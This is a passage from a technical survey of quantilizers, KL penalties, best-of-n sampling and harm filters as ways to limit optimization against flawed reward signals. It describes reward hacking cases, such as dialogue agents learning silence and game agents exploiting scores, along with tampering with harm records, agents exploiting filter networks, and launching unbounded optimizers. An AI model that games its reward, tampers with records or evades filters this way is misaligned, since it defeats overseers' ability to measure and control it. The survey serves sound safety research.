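The optimizer incurs a one-time penalty of about Δ bits for switching to the twins' behaviour, however long it goes on acting. More demonstrations help very little. They increase the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened, but the paper proves that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Similarly, developers of self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

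Suppose Δ is 20 bits and the twins get only their minimum share, about one in a million. A whole-policy quantilizer with q = 0.01 then behaves like a twin at most once in 10,000 times. With q at one in a million, it may do so every time. Step-by-step quantilizing is less safe because the imitator updates on the agent's own past actions as evidence about the person it is imitating. After about three decisions at q = 0.01, each a hundred times as likely under the twins' behaviour as under the originals', the imitator itself predicts that the agent will pursue U.

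The theorem is about an ideal that no computer can run, so the paper also reports an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. An agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model plays the student. A second model scores how positive the student's replies are, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives this score as its reward. Each conversation lasts 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), over which the agent has a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

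The agents learned to say nothing. A silent teacher gets a silent student, and an empty reply has neutral sentiment, worth 0.5. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. Both agents spent most of their budget in the first few turns. After that, silence cost almost nothing, because the base model had come to expect it. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of conversations:

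| Pair | Better teacher | More complex behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | 84.7% and 15.3% | 71.0% and 29.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | 88.7% and 11.3% | 96.0% and 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 82.3% and 17.7% | 85.7% and 14.3% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can make certain anything that the base model does once in 22,026 times. According to the paper, probably fewer than one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student's remarks with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human teachers than its budget suggests. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, leaving less per token, silence was about as frequent as in shorter conversations for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents. A per-token limit is therefore a poor guide to how strange a whole conversation may become.

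The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an optimizer can, with only a small KL divergence, redirect a real model to simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. However, silence would be simple in this task whether or not it earned the most reward, so the experiment does not test the claim that near-optimal policies are generally simple. The comparison also favours quantilizers. If the base model falls silent once in 22,026 conversations, drawing from the best 1% of complete conversations produces silence at most 0.45% of the time. But applying q = 0.01 to each token allows 4.6 nats per token, which exceeds the 20-nat budget after five tokens.

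Readers of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much regularizing to human behaviour could achieve. One said that it works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another answered that anyone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend normal behaviour to it too. A third thought that rewards can be extended further than behaviour, because people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if some of the steps would never have occurred to them. The third view seems right for tasks with a clear result, but it is also a reason to worry about hidden costs, because U is least likely to include the costs of reaching a familiar result by an unfamiliar route.

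The same discussion compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. One suggestion was to check that an output looks normal both token by token and when summarized. A summary of the silent lesson would immediately look odd, but nobody in the discussion had tested the idea.

### Retraining on selected outputs

Sampling a hundred texts for every decision is slow, so one commenter replying to Jermyn suggests training a student model on the selected texts, which would then need only one sample per decision. Another suggests feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that its ordinary good work improves over time and nobody has to ask it for anything extraordinary. Jermyn was not much reassured, because a continuous path could lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

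A gradual path doesn't help, because the cost bound weakens with each step. Suppose a firm keeps the better half of its model's outputs, trains a new model that copies them perfectly, and repeats this for ten rounds. Each round at most doubles an output's probability, so ten rounds can multiply it by up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The final model is a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 relative to the original model, although every round used q = 0.5.

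Developers use this effect deliberately. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a model to imitate the best of N of its own outputs. They point out that M rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of N^M original outputs, so ten rounds with N = 2 match one choice among 1,024 with far less computation. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes such repeated rounds as a way to improve on the result of a single round.

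Selection can also build up without anyone planning it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, consider image generators that offer users four pictures for each request. Users pick a favourite, the favourites end up in public datasets, and the next models learn from those. Each round can make a picture up to four times as likely, so ten rounds can make it up to about a million times as likely. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model retrained only on such choices loses its diversity and converges to a maximizer, which produces only the highest-scoring outputs that the first model could produce.

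Imperfect copying adds to the danger because later rounds amplify earlier mistakes. If the original model has a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous output, and each of the ten copies adds another one-in-a-million chance, the final chance can be about one in 500.

Mixing in human data limits the growth. If selected outputs make up a share s of the training data, fresh human data the rest, and a round of selection multiplies probabilities by at most K, the largest ratio r changes to at most

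(1 − s) + s·K·r.

With K = 2 and s = 25%, the ratio never exceeds 1.5. With s = 50%, the bound is 6 after ten rounds and keeps growing. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence stays bounded when real data enters every round. However, a ratio of 1.5 leaves the model hardly better than its human data, and the fresh data must be free of earlier models' outputs, which is increasingly hard to guarantee for text or pictures from the web.

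### Asking when plausible models disagree

An imitator could also refuse to guess. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design one that works like this:

1. It keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that depends on how well the model has predicted so far.
2. It treats a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
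3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any plausible model gives.
4. It draws an action with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

For example, suppose one plausible model assigns a 60% chance to a trader buying and 40% to selling. Another assigns 50% to buying, 30% to selling and 20% to cancelling a safety order. The imitator buys 50% of the time, sells 30% of the time and asks the remaining 20% of the time, so it never cancels the order by itself.

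If the true model of the demonstrator is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates the probability that the demonstrator would take an action. A quantilizer can use these lowered probabilities as its base, keep the best actions until their probabilities add up to q, and ask for help if they add up to less. Then Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action that it chooses itself, so the original cost bound holds with no error term. The true model stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* recommends the same imitator as a base for KL penalties, and proves that any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the demonstrator.

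Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible models and ran for 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which included a request. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or on about 4% of the requests, and no client left because of wrong recommendations.

The general theorems guarantee much less. The expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often. But if all the travel agent's models start with equal weight, the theorem's upper bound on that sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. This is too large to be useful over 32,768 steps, because the sum can't exceed 32,768 anyway.

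Another theorem shows that if the demonstrator is very unlikely to cause some event, the imitator is also unlikely to cause it, and the imitator's probability goes to zero as the demonstrator's does. The theorem doesn't assume a limit on harm, which is useful when disasters can always be worse. But over 1,000 steps, even with the most favourable constants, the bound is uninformative unless the demonstrator's own probability is below roughly 10⁻¹⁸⁰. This is partly because an action can come from either the imitator or the demonstrator it asks. If the imitator asks with probability θ, an action can be up to 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator alone, and these factors multiply over many steps.

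Nobody knows how to run the method with models as large as today's, and its guarantee holds only if the true model is on the list. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests that several trained networks might stand in for the plausible models, but expresses reservations about this where catastrophes are possible, because the networks may all miss the same possibility. Asking the demonstrator is also of little use on a task such as curing malaria, which the demonstrator doesn't know how to do either.

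*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that works with existing models. It needs k models, of which at least s are safe, though nobody has to know which ones. The program draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model gives to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it gives no answer. Suppose there are three models and s = 2. If one model gives an output a probability of 1% and the other two each give it one in ten million, the output has a 0.003% chance of being accepted when it is drawn. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, however "unsafe" is defined.

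A quantilizer that samples from this program and ranks "no answer" last has at most R/q times that average risk, or 500 times when R = 5 and q = 0.01. The main drawback is that the program often gives no answer. Even harmless language models often assign very different probabilities to the same long text, and the program then rejects nearly everything. The guarantee also covers only single requests, not harms that build up over several.

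### Cautious estimates of harm

The same caution can apply to predictions of harm instead of predictions of people. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories of the world, one of which is true. The average of their harm estimates may be wrong if the true theory is in the minority, but the highest estimate is never below the true one. The method therefore takes the highest estimate from all plausible theories, using the same rule for plausibility as the imitator, and blocks any action for which this estimate exceeds a limit C.

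If α is less than δ times the starting weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no estimate of the chance of harm is too low, for any action at any time. Covering every action matters for a quantilizer because estimates that were right only on average could be too low for the actions with the highest U. When the bound holds, every action that passes the filter has a true chance of harm of at most C, and the agent can be as selective as it likes among those actions without multiplying that limit by 1/q. The risks still add up over many decisions.

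Bengio and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high, so profit and safety conflict. The agent knows some features of each arm and has to learn how they affect the payout. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 moves for each setting. With a small α, the filter blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a large α, the agent earned more, but the filter usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous arms. At intermediate values, the filter did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The game has 1,024 theories, so a guarantee with δ = 5% needs an α below 0.00005, which is in the range where the filter blocks nearly every action.

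The filter can also block tampering with the records of harm. One theory is that a signal reports actual harm, and another is that it reports recorded harm. The two make identical predictions while the recording works, so both normally stay plausible. If the actual-harm theory counts tampering as harm, the filter can block the first attempt, before any data could have distinguished the theories.

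Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open. Someone has to supply data about harm, and nobody has shown how to keep the filter from being far too cautious. Searching all plausible theories before each action is too slow for realistic problems, so a neural network would have to estimate the maximum. The guarantee doesn't cover that network's errors, which the agent might learn to exploit.

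## Experiments with filtered samples from learned models

Few experiments have tested quantilizers by name, but many more have tested best-of-n sampling, a closely related method in which a program keeps the highest-scoring of n answers from a language model.

### Three games with a flawed score

Carey built quantilizers from neural networks that had learned to imitate human players, so their base distributions were only approximate. In each of three standard simulations, the agent received a flawed U in place of the true score:

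| Task | True score | U | What the reward maximizer did | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −1 for every time step | Position to the right at each step | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
| Hopper | Length of the episode plus distance travelled | Average forward lean at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score, minus a penalty for keeping the ball between two bumpers | Game score | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | 380 |

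To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrated episodes by U, kept the best fraction q, and trained a network to predict the player's action at each step of those episodes. This approximates whole-policy quantilizing, because it selects complete episodes. The description of the methods gives q as 0.125 to 0.5, but the results cover 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five random seeds.

The quantilizers had higher true scores than the reward maximizers in all three tasks, but their results against plain imitation were mixed. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while those with a larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball was the only task where Carey's theorems gave quantilizers a guarantee, because the hidden penalty there can never become a bonus.

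Carey names two errors that the theorems leave out. The agent has a sample of demonstrations instead of the true γ, and the network only approximates the selected part of γ. The second error seems to have been large in Video Pinball, where a smaller q did not reliably raise even U. U would have risen if the networks had reproduced the selected games. They likely had too little data. At q = 0.01, a network learns from about 38 episodes in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

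The Hopper agent also departed from the theory, though this happened to do no harm. Human players could push each joint only forwards, backwards or not at all, but the trained agent applied the average of the network's predictions for each joint, which could be a fractional push that no player ever made. The cost bound therefore does not apply to the most successful quantilizer in the study, because it did not choose its actions at random and it took actions to which γ gives zero probability. Its success probably came more from the demonstrations, in which people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better.

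### Why best-of-n sampling has a similar bound

The score in best-of-n sampling usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. As in Jermyn's design, no answer becomes more than n times as likely. To see why, let P_n(a) be the probability that the program returns answer a. It can return a only if at least one of the n draws is a, so

P_n(a) ≤ 1 − (1 − γ(a))ⁿ ≤ n·γ(a), and therefore E_{P_n}[c] ≤ n·E_γ[c].

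This holds for any rule that picks among the n answers, as long as c is never negative.

If no two answers have the same score, best-of-n sampling makes an answer that beats a share u of the model's answers n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. This ratio rises smoothly towards n as u approaches 1, while a quantilizer's ratio jumps from 0 to 1/q at the cut-off. The best of 100 answers falls outside the model's top 1% about 37% of the time, and its average rank is the 99.0th percentile. A quantilizer with q = 0.02 reaches the same average rank with a maximum ratio of 50, about half what best-of-n sampling needs.

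To illustrate how a flawed score affects both, suppose an answer's true quality equals its percentile rank under U, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. The table gives the average true quality.

| n, or 1/q | Best of n | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Quality rises and then collapses under both rules. The quantilizer does better at a mild setting and fails sooner, because it moves more of its probability into the top 5%.

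### How true quality changes as n grows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, relate the decline to the average error of the reward model. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between U and true quality over the base model's answers, and let r(a) = P_n(a)/γ(a). The average error in the answers that best-of-n sampling returns is then at most

E_γ[r·|error|] ≤ √(E_γ[r²]·ε²) ≤ ε·√n,

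because E_γ[r²] equals the average of r over the returned answers, and r never exceeds n. This bound counts underrated and overrated answers alike, so it needs no assumption about the sign of the hidden cost. With scores between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.25 at n = 25 and reaches 1 at n = 400, where it guarantees nothing.

A larger n also gives the model more chances to write a good answer. Accounting for both effects, Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n sampling falls short of a given better strategy by at most roughly C/n + ε√n, ignoring constants and logarithms, where C is that strategy's average density ratio against the base model. They also construct cases in which the shortfall grows as ε√n. In the worst case, even the best choice of n leaves a shortfall of about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method reduces it to about ε. For ε = 0.001, these shortfalls are about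 0.01 and 0.001.

Their alternative accepts an answer with probability proportional to how far its U exceeds a threshold, and never accepts one below the threshold. This is one of the intermediate rules that Diffractor derived from different beliefs about the errors in U. A separate setting fixes how selective the rule is, so generating more answers doesn't make it more selective, and the guaranteed performance stays the same however large n becomes.

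Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of a general knowledge test (MMLU), and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to single answers from the language model Phi-3-Mini. In each pair, the first figure is for the best of 8,192 answers and the second is for the thresholded method at its best setting.

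| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The choice of reward model matters far more than the choice of rule, and many of the differences between the rules are within the margin of error. Best-of-n sampling does well here even at n = 8,192, where the cost bound is almost uninformative. Huang and colleagues suspect that the tasks are unusually favorable to it because answers are either right or wrong, and they expect a larger gap where graders also check the reasoning.

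In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that as n grows, average true quality can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call reward hacking inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement.

Because there is a single turning point, anyone who can measure true quality on a sample of answers can easily find the best n. The program HedgeTune finds it by solving for the point where increasing n stops helping. It can also tune a softer rule, which picks at random from the n answers but gives those with higher scores a better chance. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the true reward fall as U rose among the top 5% of answers. From about n = 50, the softer rule at its best setting gave a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n sampling.

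A more realistic test used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. A large reward model supplied the "true" scores, and small ones, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preference labels, supplied U. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Where quality rose and then fell, tuning kept quality at its peak. Where the small model's scores disagreed with the large one's from the start, the best setting was no selection.

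Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the thresholded method too conservative because it restrains good and bad departures from the base model alike. They instead lower the score of each answer that looks unfamiliar. A second network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, and its error on a new answer measures how unusual that answer is. They trained this network only on GSM8K problems and tested it with the language model Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n and the accuracy at n = 512.

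| Ranking by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On the reasoning problems of BIG-Bench Hard, selecting by the reward model alone cut accuracy to a tenth of its peak. Taking familiarity into account improved results on all three tests, and on the two that the second network had not trained on, familiarity alone did better than familiarity combined with the reward model. This supports staying close to the base when U is poor. It would be less encouraging for a task that needs an unusual answer, because the method penalizes an unfamiliar proof whether it is brilliant or fraudulent.

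### Filtering a model's answer as it writes

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, select among single tokens instead of complete answers. For each possible next token, a small network estimates the probability v that the finished answer will be safe. The program discards tokens with v below a threshold τ and draws from the rest in proportion to their base-model probabilities.

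This is nearly the quantilizer's rule, with a fixed score as the cut-off instead of a fixed share of the probability. The share that survives therefore varies. If only one token in a thousand passes, the surviving tokens become a thousand times as likely, and such factors multiply over the answer. In place of a cap on this ratio, Einbinder and colleagues limit how often the filter interferes without need. Let p be the base model's chance of answering a prompt safely. Among answers that would have been safe anyway, the share that the filter changes is at most the average of

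[τ/(1 − τ)]·[(1 − p)/p].

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.3, this limit is 4.8%. It does not grow with the length of the answers because, among answers that end safely, the odds of an unsafe ending stay constant on average as the text is generated, and a quantity with a constant average seldom rises far above its starting value. The proof assumes that v is exact. When v is estimated, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate sample of safe answers.

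They compared the filter with Controlled Decoding, which multiplies each token's probability by an exponential function of v. In one comparison on three sets of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless answers from 84%, 76% and 86% to 93.5%, 93.5% and 92.5%, while Controlled Decoding raised it to 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. When they added random errors of various sizes to v, the filter still did better in most cases, because an error changes the filter's choice only if it moves a token across the threshold. However, the same language model labelled the answers for training and judged the results, so anything it consistently misjudges would have gone unnoticed.

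The study adds a useful measure of how much of the base model's good behaviour remains after selection, which a cap on the density ratio doesn't provide. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 discards 99% of its base distribution, including most of the harmless part. However, the new limit doesn't cover harms that v fails to predict, which may become much more common among the tokens that pass.

### What a KL limit allows

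Under a KL penalty, the best policy also multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential function of its score. If U ranges from 0 to 1 and the penalty is w per nat of divergence, this policy is proportional to γ(a)·exp(U(a)/w). With w = 0.1, a top-scoring answer can become up to about 22,000 times as likely as under γ. Huang and colleagues show that their thresholded rule limits this ratio to roughly 1/w, or about 10.

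Rényi divergences are a family of measures that connects the KL divergence to the quantilizer's cap. The KL divergence has order 1, and the divergence of infinite order is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Higher orders give more weight to the actions whose probability has risen most. Suppose, for example, that a disaster has a probability of one in a million under γ, and designers hold one of these divergences at 4.6 nats, the logarithm of 100.

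| Measure held at 4.6 nats | Largest chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| KL divergence (order 1) | 38% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 1% |
| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 0.025% |
| Largest density ratio (infinite order) | 0.01% |

Tightening the KL limit reduces the risk, but slowly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL limit keeps the probability of exploiting a grader small when both the limit and the reference model's probability of doing so are small. With a limit of 0.01 nats, the largest chance of disaster in the illustration is 0.16%, still about 1,600 times the original chance.

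### When errors in the score have heavy tails

The two kinds of limit differ most when a few outputs have enormous scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if U is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average U with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. If errors in U cause the heavy tail, the policy's average true value may be no higher than the base model's.

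The construction raises the total probability of outputs with U above t to a constant divided by t. For example, suppose U exceeds t with probability 1/t² under γ for every t above 1, so its average is 2. Raising that probability to 10/t increases the average to about 22 in every row of this table.

| t | Chance of U > t under γ | New chance | KL divergence (nats) | Density ratio above t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
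| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.60 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0.08 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10 million |

The KL divergence shrinks while the density ratio grows. The policy in the last row has almost no KL divergence from the base model, but its gain comes entirely from outputs that the base model would almost never produce. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an average U of 20 and a density ratio of 100. If every output with U above 1,000 is a disaster, the quantilizer's chance of disaster is 0.01%, compared with 1% for the policy in the second row.

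However, a cap on the ratio does not make selection useful. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that samples from the base distribution conditional on U being at least t. This agent is a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a base sample reaches t. They assume that U is the sum of true value and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, average true value returns to the base model's level as t grows, because an extremely high score is far more likely to come from a very large error than from an exceptionally good output. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, average true value grows without limit. So with heavy-tailed errors, making q very small adds risk and eventually brings no benefit.

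Whether the error is independent of the true value matters as much as how heavy the error's tails are. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the true value is normally distributed, and the score is exact except for mediocre outputs, where it has a normally distributed error with high variance. Neither the value nor the error has heavy tails, but the highest scores still come from mediocre outputs.

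To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two of them, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama 7B chat model with one. The scores on the written text looked approximately normal. A deliberate search for high-scoring sequences found little to exploit, since using the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. They conclude that the reward models they tested were probably light-tailed, but they could not search all sequences and thought future sources of reward might differ.

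Later attacks did find extreme scores. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use an attack that searches directly among tokens and finds nonsense that a reward model scores abnormally highly. They trained a Qwen3-1.7B model to carry out the attack on 5,000 prompts. Under a KL penalty, the attacked reward model's score kept rising, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both scores rose and levelled off. They got similar results when they made an ordinary reward heavy-tailed by raising it to the sixth, eighth or tenth power.

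These experiments support penalizing large density ratios more heavily, but they don't fully separate the effect of the kind of penalty from the effect of its strength. Zhang and colleagues gave every order the same weight. A higher-order Rényi divergence is always at least as large as the KL divergence, so the higher orders also restrained the model more. A weaker Rényi penalty or a stronger KL penalty might narrow the gap.

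Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, best-of-n sampling raises average U by at most a power of the logarithm of n. They infer that this method avoids the severe failures of KL penalties. However, the theorem limits only how far U can rise and does not limit how far true quality can fall. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard dropped to 1.7% even though the density ratio was at most 512.

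### Harms that these tests could not reveal

These experiments measure common failures, such as wrong answers, harmful replies and falls, for which a few hundred trials are enough. They would usually miss rare disasters. Suppose one in a million of a model's answers is disastrous and the reward model always ranks such answers first. The best of 512 answers would then be disastrous about once in 2,000 prompts, so a test with 800 prompts would have a 66% chance of showing no disaster. Even if one occurred, a program that checks only the final number in an arithmetic problem would miss it.

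The tests also stop after one answer or one game, so none of them measured harm that builds up over a series of separately selected answers. Carey's games involve many steps, but the selection is among complete episodes, and all the harm happens within a single episode.

None of the agents could build or launch another agent either. A grader only scored the language models' answers as text, so a script written to start an unlimited optimizer would have had no effect. Developers could study part of this danger without running such scripts by giving a model tasks in which it can delegate to another agent and counting how often the selected answer delegates as n grows.
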